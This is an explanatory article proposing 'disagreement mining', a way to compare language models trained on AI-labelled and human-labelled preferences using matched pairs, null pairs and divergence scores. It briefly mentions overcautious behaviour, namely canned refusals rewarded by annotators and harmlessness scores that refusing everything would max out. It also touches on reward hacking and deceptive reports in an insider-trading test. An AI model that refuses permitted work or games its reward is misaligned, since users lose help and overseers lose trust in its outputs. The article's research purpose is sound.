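# Disagreement mining between models trained on AI feedback and on human feedback

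## What the two kinds of training are, and what equal average scores leave open

Disagreement mining is a proposed method for comparing two language models whose training differed only in whether people or a language model labelled which answers were better. In the best-known comparison of the two kinds of training, human raters liked the resulting models about equally on everyday tasks. The models may still differ on unusual requests, such as those where honesty conflicts with kindness, and an average over ordinary prompts gives such requests very little weight. To look for these differences, a researcher runs both models on a large collection of prompts, picks out the prompts where their responses differ most, and shows those responses to people who do not know which model wrote which.

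### From labels to a working model

Human feedback means preference labels or scores from people that developers use to train a model. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied them to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

Developers start by fine-tuning a pretrained model on examples of good answers. This gives a supervised baseline that can follow instructions tolerably well. They then collect two responses to each of many prompts, and annotators mark the better one. From these marks the developers train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, training minimises

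$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The quantity $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$ serves as the predicted probability that a person would prefer $y_1$. Equal scores predict a coin flip, and a lead of one point predicts about 73%.

The last step produces the policy, the model that answers users. It begins as a copy of the supervised baseline, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise something like

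$$(1-\beta)\,r(x,y) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where the second term penalises the policy for drifting away from the baseline. Without that penalty, the policy can end up producing text that scores highly and reads badly, a failure known as reward hacking.

The labels therefore reach the policy only through the reward model. When a prompt is unlike anything the annotators saw, the reward model has to extrapolate, and it may do so poorly. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, report that reward models trained on human preferences generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs, and that strong AI judges do better on them. So when two policies differ on a rare prompt, the cause may be extrapolation, and the policy may seem to express a view that no annotator held.

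Training on AI feedback can work the same way as training on human feedback, except that a language model labels the responses. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe one way to collect these labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They gave an off-the-shelf language model a short instruction, a prompt and two candidate responses, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2". The result is a soft label, such as 0.6 against 0.4. Language models tend to favour responses in a particular position, so Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. When the two candidates were swapped, their largest labelling model still chose the same position in 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so in 56%. The reward model is then trained on the soft labels, which Lee and colleagues say can be seen as a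 kind of distillation, where a smaller model learns to reproduce a larger model's judgements.

A labelling model needs instructions about what "better" means, and the best-known way of giving them comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote two sets of 16 short principles about harmlessness, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. The developers then fine-tuned on the rewrites. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of responses, each under a principle drawn at random from the second set, and those comparisons trained the reward model. People supplied no harmlessness labels, but the reward model also learned from their 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, alongside the 182,831 comparisons the model made, so it combined human and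 AI feedback. The resulting policies also had a different starting point from the human-feedback policies that Bai and colleagues plotted beside them. The experiment shows that the approach works, but for both reasons it gives little evidence about the effect of changing the label source alone.

### The comparison behind the parity claim

Lee and colleagues tried to isolate that change. Their paper, first circulated in 2023, is the usual source for the claim that AI feedback is as good as human feedback. They trained small policies from PaLM 2, a family of Google models that is now several generations old, and used the largest PaLM 2 model as the labeller. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in conversation, and giving harmless replies in conversation. Human raters then compared the outputs in about 2,000 rating instances, with three raters for each.

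| What the raters judged | AI-feedback model | Human-feedback model | Supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred over the baseline | 71% | 73% | n/a |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred over the baseline | 63% | 64% | n/a |
| Harmless dialogue: rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

Raters preferred the AI-feedback model to the human-feedback model 50% of the time on summaries and 52% of the time on helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Correcting for response length changed the rates to 47% and 50%, which is not a substantive difference.

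This is decent evidence that those particular models performed equally well on the two quality tasks. On harmlessness, the AI-feedback model was 12 points ahead, a statistically significant difference. Later papers have not always kept this distinction. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites the experiment as "validating AI feedback as a substitute", while the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AI feedback as "competitive in some settings", which seems closer to what Lee and colleagues found.

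The AI and human labels differed a good deal, even though the outcomes were similar. Lee and colleagues found that the AI labels agreed with the human ones at most 78% of the time on summaries, 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for summaries is inflated because they kept only examples on which the human annotators had been confident. Much of the roughly 28% disagreement on harmlessness is probably noise from careless clicks, close calls, or annotators who differ among themselves, rather than a difference in norms. Even a reward model trained on the human labels predicted fresh human labels on harmlessness only 72.1% of the time, hardly better than the 69.7% for the one trained on AI labels. Some of the disagreement may be systematic, but overall agreement rates cannot separate that from noise.

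Lee and colleagues read summaries from the two policies side by side and noticed that the human-feedback model sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age for the author of a post, where the AI-feedback model did not. The AI-feedback model sometimes wrote less fluently. They then asked annotators to rank 70 pairs of summaries blind for accuracy, coverage and coherence, found no significant difference, and left a more systematic analysis to others. With 70 pairs, they could have detected only a large effect. They also made the comparison on summarization, the task where a difference in values has the least room to appear.

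### What an average can conceal

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a rater prefers the AI-feedback model's response to prompt $x$. The win rate is the average of $p(x)$ over the test prompts. It is 50% if $p(x)$ is one half on every prompt, as it would be for two models that behave almost identically, but also if raters favour one model nine times in ten on half of the prompts and the other model nine times in ten on the rest. Raters in the experiment had to rank responses without ties, so their choice between equivalent summaries was effectively random. If nearly all the pairs in a test set are equivalent, the win rate will be near 50% whichever model raters prefer on the few remaining prompts.

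The harmless rates have the same weakness even though they differ. Suppose, to simplify, that each response is judged either harmless or harmful. The 12-point gap is then the share of prompts on which only the AI-feedback model was harmless, minus the share on which only the human-feedback model was. The gap doesn't reveal the size of either share. At one extreme, the AI-feedback model was harmless wherever the other model was, and on another 12% of prompts. At the other, it failed on 12% of prompts that the human-feedback model handled well and succeeded on 24% that the human-feedback model got wrong. The discordance rate, the share of prompts on which exactly one model is acceptable, could therefore lie anywhere from 12% to 36% with the same published percentages. The second case would be a serious problem for anyone thinking of replacing human labels, because the higher-scoring model would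 fail on many prompts that the other model handled well.

A harmlessness score also depends in part on how raters are told to treat refusals. A model that declined every request would score 100%. Bai and colleagues saw a milder form of this in earlier work, where the model trained on human feedback often gave canned refusals on sensitive subjects, apparently because the annotators had rewarded them. For the Constitutional AI tests, they told raters to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness between their helpful-only model and their helpful-and-harmless model then looked much smaller than before, which they attributed mainly to the new instruction.

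Lee and colleagues asked only whether each response was harmless or harmful, because many responses were "equally safe" and therefore hard to rank. That is a sensible reason, but the resulting labels don't show whether the AI-feedback model judged requests better or merely refused more of them. It is unclear which to expect, because the human labels came from an Anthropic dataset from the period when, Bai and colleagues suspect, annotators were rewarding evasion. If so, the human-feedback model should have been the more evasive of the two and scored well for it, yet it scored lower. Distinguishing between the explanations would require prompts that sound dangerous but are not, so that refusing them is a mistake.

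### Whether parity has held up since

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the three-task experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the trade-offs between the two kinds of data as still under investigation. The newer evidence comes from related questions and is mixed.

Human and AI labels can agree much more often than they did with PaLM 2. *TaP* (2025), which presents a framework for generating preference data, compared labels from people and language models on 300 randomly chosen prompts. People and models agreed close to 80% of the time, and 90% in the best case, while people agreed with one another a little under 80% of the time. However, each pair of responses came from two different models, and such pairs may be easier to tell apart than two samples from one model. The language models also agreed with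 each other more than 90% of the time. This could mean that they are all accurate or, equally, that they share a bias, in which case adding more of them as labellers would not help.

Results on trained policies seem to depend on the training algorithm. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares models trained on the original human labels of Anthropic's dataset with models trained on labels from a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model, human raters preferred the human-labelled version of Llama 3.2 3B in 65% of comparisons and the probe-labelled version in 21%. With a related algorithm, identity preference optimization, the probe-labelled models did better. The samples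 were small, and the evidence on AI feedback is indirect because the labels came from a probe rather than from a language model choosing between two answers. Still, the results suggest that claims of parity should specify the algorithm as well as the label source.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, assume that AI labels differ systematically from human preference rather than matching it, with known biases such as favouring longer answers. To correct for this, they have the AI also label a small set of pairs that people have already labelled, use this set to estimate how far the AI labels distort the training objective, and subtract the distortion. On sentiment generation, summarisation and dialogue, this brought performance close to that of a model trained entirely on human labels. The correction would have little point if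 uncorrected AI labels already produced the same policy as human labels, though researchers who propose a correction have reason to choose settings that need one.

None of these comparisons is about norms as such. The closest work is *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, in which Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) study how annotators choose between answers when principles conflict. For example, when a tired and unfocused user asks for health advice, an assistant ought to be accurate, refer the user to a doctor and avoid causing alarm. Annotators who rank those aims differently will choose different answers. Buyl and colleagues measured how annotators weighed such principles in two safety datasets, one of them the Anthropic dataset that Lee and colleagues used. The priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from those in the human labels. Reward models fine-tuned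 on human preferences could follow the human priorities closely, but reinforcement learning did not reliably transfer those priorities to the policy. If that is right, comparing labels, or even reward models, can miss differences between the models that people use.

It therefore remains plausible that, with a strong labeller and a well-chosen algorithm, models trained on AI feedback match those trained on human feedback in average everyday quality. There is much less evidence that the two share the same norms, and the one study that looked at conflicting principles suggests they don't.

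### One prompt from search to verdict

Disagreement mining would approach the question through individual cases. Two models are trained from the same starting point, on the same prompts and responses, and by the same procedure, with only the source of the labels changed. Keeping everything else equal is harder than it sounds. Both models then answer every prompt in a large pool. Suppose one prompt is from a woman whose mother has dementia and asks every evening when her husband will be home. He died in March. The daughter wants a few sentences she can say to make her mother believe he is working late.

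The human-feedback model writes the sentences. The AI-feedback model, whose labeller worked from a principle about honesty, declines to write something false and suggests asking the mother to talk about her husband instead. A program gives the prompt a divergence score, which measures how differently the two models respond, and the score is high enough to single out the prompt from several hundred thousand others. The researchers then check a null pair, two human-feedback models that differ only in their random seeds. Both write the sentences, which makes it less likely that the original difference arose by chance in training.

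They then change one fact at a time. If the mother is recovering from an operation and her memory is sound, both models decline and advise telling her the truth. If the husband is alive and really is working late, both write the message. The difference between the models seems to depend on the mother having an illness that would make her hear the news as if for the first time every evening. Edits like these form a contrast set, which turns a single example into a hypothesis about what the models treat differently.

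Five raters now see both answers from the original case, without knowing which model wrote which, and judge whether each is acceptable. Four accept the comforting sentences and two accept the refusal. Only one answer has majority approval, so the case counts towards the discordance rate. If the raters had accepted both answers, the prompt would still be a divergence, but a harmless one. Because the search picked this prompt for the models' disagreement, the verdict can't show how common such cases are, which has to be estimated separately.

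The verdict also doesn't prove the human-feedback model right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who labelled its training data, since success shows only that the model has fitted their labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotations express no real preference, particularly on value-laden questions. Raters for a case like the daughter's would need to come from outside the original pool of annotators and have time to think.

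As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run this whole procedure on a matched pair. Lee and colleagues came closest, with two nearly matched models and a brief reading of where their summaries diverged. Other researchers have tried the later steps in different settings. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two AI judges against a benchmark's labels on 990 items. People who could not see those labels then re-judged every item that at least one judge had got wrong, along with a control sample that both had got right. The results indicated that the gap between the judges was real and not caused by faulty labels. *When Models Disagree* (2026) describes a pipeline for analysing public comments on policy, in which people focus on the comments that four language models still disagree about. Both projects used models whose training differed in many ways, so neither could trace a disagreement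 to the source of the training labels.

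## Training two models that differ only in who labelled the data

A matched pair is two models trained the same way, except that people labelled the data for one and a language model labelled it for the other. Replacing people with a model usually changes other things too, including how the question is put to the labeller, how consistent the labels are, and how long the favoured answers tend to be. Any of these changes could make the two models disagree for reasons that have little to do with differences between human and AI judgement.

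### Building the pair

Both models should start from the same supervised checkpoint, because differences between starting models can easily outweigh the effect of the labels. Sharma, Keh and colleagues trained two base models on AI-labelled responses in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), then swapped the data so that each learned from responses the other had written. The choice of base model affected the results far more than the choice of responses. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons against a reference model when trained on its own data and 68.5% when trained on Llama's, while Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral's.

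The researchers then sample two responses to each training prompt from the shared checkpoint and give every pair to both labellers. The labellers need to see the same responses as well as the same prompts, since two labellers with identical preferences could produce different training signals if they judged different responses. Xia and colleagues have to reweight their data for this reason when the human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs come from different generators.

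A pair that either labeller skips should be left out of both sets, though this can discard useful data. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, could not report how well Llama-3 labelled harmlessness because its safety training led to too many invalid judgements. Refusals like these probably occur on the prompts where norms are most likely to conflict, so finding a labeller that answers is better than deleting the pairs.

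The next step is to train two reward models, one on each set of labels, with the same architecture, initial weights and order of training examples. Each reward model is then used to train a policy. The policies' training data will differ, because each policy writes its own responses and learns from their scores. This difference is an effect of the labels, so the experiment doesn't need to control for it.

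The penalty for drifting from the starting checkpoint is harder to match. People disagree with one another, so a reward model trained on their labels will tend to give smaller score gaps than one trained on consistent AI labels. Under the same penalty, the policy trained on AI feedback will then usually move further from that checkpoint. Researchers can hold either the penalty or the distance moved constant, and it seems best to report both. A similar mismatch arises if the AI labels are probabilities, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, while each person picks a winner. One solution is to draw a single winner at random from the AI's probabilities.

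### Why the method needs a null pair

Two models trained on the same labels will still differ, because the order of the examples, the initial weights and the responses sampled from the policy all vary with the random seed. When He and colleagues trained a summariser with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, its win rate over three seeds averaged 66%, give or take 5 points. With their own algorithm, the win rate varied by only about half a point, so the amount of noise depends on the training procedure. These win rates are averages over a thousand test prompts, and responses to a single prompt will vary much more.

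A search through hundreds of thousands of prompts will pick up some of this noise because it looks for extremes. Suppose 3,000 of 300,000 prompts exceed a cut-off on the divergence score for the matched pair, and 1,800 exceed it for a null pair, two human-feedback models trained with different seeds. About 60% of the 3,000 could then have exceeded the cut-off with no change in who labelled the data. Without the null pair, a researcher might attribute all 3,000 to AI feedback.

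Training several models per label source helps, but it doesn't establish whether label source explains the disagreement on a single prompt. Three human-feedback models and three AI-feedback models can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways. If label source had no effect, the division by label source would still separate the responses to a prompt best one time in ten. With five models of each kind, the chance falls to one in 126, which is still weak evidence when the prompt is one of several hundred thousand. Claims about label source should therefore rest on groups of similar prompts.

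Changing only the seed also leaves out variation among annotators, so a second kind of null pair uses two sets of human labels from different annotators. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) give an idea of how much this variation matters. They analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo each judged the same 10,000 pairs of responses. They gave each of a list of traits a score between −1 and 1 that combines how often, beyond chance, the preferred response had more of the trait with how often the two responses differed in that trait at all.

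| Trait of the response | Experts (two sets) | Non-experts (two sets) | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

Two sets from the same kind of annotator never differed by more than 0.02. On verbosity, however, GPT-4 Turbo was closer to the non-experts than the non-experts were to the experts. A matched pair whose human labels came from experts could therefore show a "human versus AI" difference in length that would barely appear with labels from non-experts, so researchers should report which people gave the human feedback. On formality, GPT-4 Turbo differed from both experts and non-experts.

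Every comparison in MultiPref has labels from several people and from GPT-4 Turbo, so the dataset could supply both a small matched pair and a null pair. Researchers would probably want to add labels from a current model, since GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2024.

### What else changes with the labeller

The labelling model may know more or less than the human annotators, and the effect of that difference is easy to mistake for an effect of the method. For example, open-source developers often fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preferences from GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues found that the second step raised win rates by more than 10 points for most base models. But fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4, with no preference training, did at least as well, and adding GPT-4's feedback after that helped little. Much of the benefit therefore came from access to a stronger model.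 The study had no human-feedback condition, and Sharma and colleagues caution against extending the result to human feedback.

An AI-feedback model might give different medical advice because its labeller knew more medicine, and a researcher might mistake this for a difference in values. One check is to train several AI-feedback models, using weaker and stronger labellers from the same family. If a divergence appears only with the weak labellers, it probably comes from labeller error rather than different values.

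Instructions are another confound. In the earlier example of the mother with dementia, the labelling model worked from a principle about honesty. If the human annotators had been asked only to pick the better answer, the two trained models might differ because of the principle, and people who had read it might have chosen the same way as the AI. Giving both labellers identical instructions shows how people and an AI apply the same text. Researchers could instead let each labeller work from its usual instructions, which compares two training recipes as developers use them. This is also useful, but it can't isolate the labeller's effect. A researcher with a larger budget could train four models, with people and an AI each labelling with and without the written principles, and add a fifth whose labeller received a paraphrase of them.

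The format of the question can matter even more. He and colleagues tested ten labelling models on 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets. In one condition, the model chose between the two responses. In the other, it scored each response, and the higher score counted as its choice. The table gives the share of pairs on which three of the models matched the human label.

| Labelling model | Harmlessness, choosing | Harmlessness, scoring | Helpfulness, choosing | Helpfulness, scoring |
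|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 60% | 82% | 68% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| Qwen2-72B | 67% | 74% | 71% | 73% |

They averaged the choices over both orders of presentation, so a preference for the first answer can't explain the gap. For Llama-3.1-405B, the two formats' agreement with people on harmlessness differs by 21 percentage points, so they must have produced different labels on at least 21% of pairs. The scores disagreed with people on only 18%, so changing the question altered more labels than replacing people with the scoring model did. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the format. Even so, a researcher who asked people to choose and a model to score, or the reverse, would have little idea whether the labeller or the format had caused a divergence. People and the model should answer the same question, and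 a second AI-feedback model trained on labels from the other format would form a useful null pair with the first.

AI judges tend to favour longer answers and models similar to themselves, as Xia and colleagues note. But training on AI labels doesn't always make responses longer. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained on AI choices wrote about 650 characters in reply to helpfulness prompts, against 275 for a model trained on human labels. On harmlessness prompts they wrote about 45 characters, enough for little more than a brief refusal, against 115 for the model trained on human labels. The labels may not explain the difference, because the AI labels were for fresh responses that the policy wrote during training, while the human labels came from a fixed dataset. As a check, researchers could train another pair of models on a subset of the data in which the longer response wins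 equally often under both sets of labels. This shouldn't replace the main comparison, because it might remove a real difference in norms if people prefer some long answers for the extra care they take.

The remaining confound is difficult to remove because developers have trained nearly every capable labelling model partly on human preferences. AI feedback therefore partly reflects the judgement of earlier, unknown annotators, which probably makes matched pairs look more alike. If a search found no divergence, the reason might be that the AI labeller had already been trained to agree with people. A labeller with no preference training would avoid this problem, but it would probably follow instructions badly.

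Models can also influence human labels, if annotators consult a chatbot. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements on 3,957 safety-relevant items from 416 people, some of whom had AI help. On items that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, unaided panels of three were right 37% of the time, while panels who saw a shortlist of answers from Sonnet were right 21% of the time. The comparison is observational, so the help may not explain the whole difference. Still, the human labels for a matched pair of models should come from annotators who have no access to a model while they work.

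### How a gap in the labels becomes a gap in behaviour

Following Xia and colleagues, let $g(y_1,y_2\mid x)$ be the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ for prompt $x$, and let $\tilde g(y_1,y_2\mid x)$ be the same probability for the AI labeller. The label-level divergence is $|\tilde g-g|$. A single human label is one draw from $g$ and therefore a poor estimate of it. Even with five people's labels, the estimate has a standard error of about 22 percentage points when opinion is evenly split.

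If each reward model fits its labels perfectly, the lead it gives $y_1$ over $y_2$ is the log-odds of the corresponding preference, where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The reward-level divergence is the difference between the two leads:

$$\Delta_r=\operatorname{logit}(\tilde g)-\operatorname{logit}(g).$$

For the policy, it is convenient to divide the training objective given earlier by $1-\beta$, so that training maximises $r-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ with $\lambda=\beta/(1-\beta)$. The exact optimum is $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\lambda)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting checkpoint. Comparing the two policies' odds of writing $y_1$ rather than $y_2$ gives the policy-level divergence:

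$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}(y_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{H}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{H}}(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\Delta_r}{\lambda}.$$

The starting checkpoint cancels, but only because both policies share it.

When the penalty is weak, training can turn a modest difference of opinion between labellers into opposite behaviour. Take $\lambda=0.1$ and a starting model that is equally likely to write either response. If 45% of people and 60% of AI labels favour $y_1$, the human-feedback policy will write $y_1$ rather than $y_2$ about 12% of the time, and the AI-feedback policy 98% of the time. If the figures are instead 75% and 95%, the label gap is larger, but both policies write $y_1$ more than 99.9% of the time, and a search through their responses would find no disagreement. Whether the two kinds of labeller fall on opposite sides of an even split matters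 more than how far apart they are, and an overall agreement figure doesn't capture this.

Real training is messier, partly because reward models don't fit their labels perfectly. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment resistance as the share of pairs in a preference dataset where the trained reward model scores the response people rejected higher than the one they chose. It reports 26% for a small open-source reward model on the 160,800 pairs of Anthropic's dataset, even though the model had trained on those pairs. The abstract seems to link this figure to pairs where an AI labeller disagreed with people, but the paper's calculation covers the whole dataset.

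Revel and colleagues also compared human preferences with AI judgement. They had GPT-4 Turbo tag each response as helpful or harmless, and derived a preference from the tags. The tags gave no preference on 73% of pairs. On the rest, the derived preference agreed with people 86% of the time where the reward model had ranked the pair correctly both before and after training on the dataset, but only 34% of the time where the reward model had been wrong both times. In the latter cases, a reward model trained on human labels mostly agreed with the AI rather than with people. If human and AI labels differed on such a pair, the difference would shrink in the reward models before it could affect a policy.

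It's unclear how much was lost. Some of the human labels were probably careless, and a reward model should ignore those. Revel and colleagues also found many pairs hard to tell apart. Their reward model had only 435 million parameters, so a larger one might have followed the human labels more closely. They did not train a policy.

A small difference between the two sets of labels can also grow during training. Rewording a sample of the responses while keeping their meaning lowered the reward model's agreement with people from 74% to 71%, apparently because it changed how positive the text sounded. If AI labels favour a formal tone slightly more than human labels do, the two reward models could carry that difference over to unfamiliar prompts where tone is correlated with something more important, such as refusal. It therefore makes sense to keep the labels and reward scores for each matched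 pair. If the policies differ on a prompt but the labellers agreed on similar training pairs, the likely cause is extrapolation or chance.

### Where people and AI judges disagree

In MultiPref, the traits on which annotators differed most all concerned style. On ordinary conversations, GPT-4 Turbo mostly favoured the same traits as people, but more strongly. These results are correlations, and an AI judged which response had more of each trait, so they can't show that anyone was rewarding length for its own sake. But they suggest that an unfiltered search for disagreements will mainly return longer, more formal or more heavily formatted answers.

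Shi and colleagues come closer to the cases that disagreement mining is meant to find. Unaided panels of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but only the panels were right on 12.7% of items and only Sonnet on 15.5%. This pattern depended heavily on the kind of case.

| Kind of case | Only the people right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply, when the two are nearly identical | 42 | 25 |
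| Preferred reply, other pairs | 28 | 75 |
| Honest reports in an insider-trading scenario | 31 | 2 |
| Deceptive reports in the same scenario | 0 | 4 |
| Unsafe tasks for a household robot | 48 | 2 |
| Safe tasks for a household robot | 1 | 15 |
| Cultural questions, Sonnet accepted several answers | 96 | 23 |
| Cultural questions, Sonnet accepted one answer | 20 | 133 |

Sonnet was stricter than people in accusing honest assistants of deception, but more lenient in letting the robot carry out dangerous tasks that people would have refused. Gemini 3 Flash showed the same tendencies, though less strongly on the robot tasks, where people were right in 20 of the disagreements over unsafe requests and Gemini in 8. The result on cultural questions mostly reflects the test's design, since 1,141 of the 1,227 questions have exactly one correct answer, so accepting several is nearly always a mistake.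 For the preferred replies, "right" only means matching the choice of the person who had the original conversation, and the judges did not see all of that conversation's context.

These rates would overstate those in ordinary use, because Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which their screening models scored below 70%. The judges were also answering questions with known answers, unlike questions about conflicts between honesty and kindness. The results are still useful for deciding where to search. Good places to start would be honest conduct that looks suspicious and plainly worded requests that involve a physical hazard. Near-identical replies seem less promising, because a policy that picked the wrong one would behave almost the same.

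Searching only where the AI labeller is unsure would be a mistake. When Sonnet gave inconsistent answers to cultural questions, people won most of the disagreements (33 to 17), but on reasoning puzzles Sonnet won more (17 to 11). Sonnet's errors were also more strongly correlated with Gemini's (0.60) than with people's (0.41). A second AI labeller is therefore a poor substitute for human labels, but a good way to check whether a divergence is peculiar to one model.

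### When only released models are available

Most researchers can't train a matched pair at the scale of a commercial model, and the labels behind released models are usually mixed or undisclosed. Researchers can still compare two released models' responses to the same prompts, but they can't attribute the differences to the source of the labels.

One of the comparisons by Findeis and colleagues shows why. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and an experimental version appeared on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two answers. On the scale from −1 to 1, the experimental version scored 0.97 for being more verbose than the public one and 0.95 for being more enthusiastic. If two versions of one model can differ this much, a disagreement between a Claude model and a GPT model over a moral dilemma could have many causes besides who labelled their training data. Agreement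 would be equally hard to interpret, since both may have learned from a mixture of human and AI labels.

Successive checkpoints of one model make a better comparison. Revel and colleagues could compare their reward model with an earlier version because OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had released both. The later version was trained on the same data plus Anthropic's dataset, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding a dataset, but not the effect of who labelled it.

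To test the effect of the label source, the best option is probably to train a small matched pair from an open checkpoint, using public human labels and new AI labels for the same responses. Disagreements between released models can then supply candidate prompts. Suppose two commercial models disagree about whether to report a colleague's minor fraud. If the small pair disagrees in the same way and its null pair does not, the label source becomes a plausible explanation. If the two small models agree with each other, the label source could still be the cause, because a small model may not be able to represent the distinction on which the larger ones differ.

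## Scoring divergence and selecting prompts from a pool

Once both models are trained, a program gives every prompt in the pool a divergence score and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Scoring has to take little enough compute to repeat hundreds of thousands of times, and the score should depend on what the models do rather than how they phrase it.

### Scoring a prompt by what the models do

Suppose a user wants a job reference for a friend and asks the model to leave out that the friend was dismissed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may write the reference on one attempt and refuse on the next. A researcher therefore samples each model several times, say ten, and has another language model code each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Suppose the AI-feedback model refuses seven times, helps in part twice and helps fully once, while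 the human-feedback model's counts are two, three and five. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the differences in each code's share:

$$\tfrac12\big(|0.7-0.2|+|0.2-0.3|+|0.1-0.5|\big)=0.5$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no code appears in both.

Two batches of responses from a single model also differ, so part of the 0.5 distance may be chance. If the AI-feedback model's true rates were 70%, 20% and 10%, two batches of ten responses from it would be 0.20 apart on average. The figure for the human-feedback model would be 0.24. A more direct check is to mix the twenty codes and split them at random into two groups of ten. The groups are at least 0.5 apart about 10% of the time, so this prompt is weak evidence that the models differ.

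Comparing pairs of responses can correct for the noise. The codes differ in 75 of the 100 pairs that contain one response from each model. They differ in 23 of the 45 pairs (51%) from the AI-feedback model and 31 of the 45 (69%) from the human-feedback model, an average of 60%. The difference between 75% and 60%, 15 percentage points, can serve as a corrected score. This score averages zero when both models have the same distribution, however erratic they are. The total variation distance lacks this property, so it favours prompts on which both models are erratic.

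Such prompts are common among sensitive requests. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. It sampled each model twenty times per request at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random the wording is. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one code. One request for a copyrighted passage produced ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones from the same model. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always give the same answer, 5–12% of requests changed code over five runs. Some of those changes came from the judge model that assigned the codes. Two judges agreed on 89% of the responses that both coded.

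By Larsen's measure, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. This suggests that models are least consistent where the boundary of harm is unclear. A matched pair is also likely to differ over norms on such requests, so discarding every unstable prompt would remove some of the cases the search is meant to find.

Larsen recommends between one and ten samples per prompt, depending on the temperature, to find a model's usual decision. Comparing two distributions takes more samples. If a model refuses about half the time, its estimated refusal rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten samples and 7 with fifty. But even ten samples from each model on 300,000 prompts would mean six million responses. It takes less compute to start with two or three samples per model and draw more only for prompts that look promising.

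### Why the highest scores are partly luck

The highest of many noisy scores tend to come from prompts where the noise was large by chance. Suppose two models behave identically on all 300,000 prompts, and on 15,000 of those their responses are as mixed as in the job reference example. About 1,500 of the 15,000 would still get a distance of 0.5 or more. Chance alone would then produce every one of the striking disagreements a researcher found in the top thousand prompts.

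Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies it in systems that repeatedly keep the best-scoring of several proposed changes. Leaving out a term that is zero when the test set is fresh, it gives the expected overstatement of the top candidate as

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and $\kappa_K$ is how far the largest of $K$ scores is expected to exceed the average, in standard deviations. For normally distributed scores, $\kappa_K$ is about 3.2 with 1,000 candidates and 3.9 with 10,000. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and half the variance is noise, the highest-scoring of 10,000 prompts will have a measured score about 0.39 above the average, but its true score will be only about 0.2 above. Divergence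 scores aren't normally distributed, since most prompts score near zero, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

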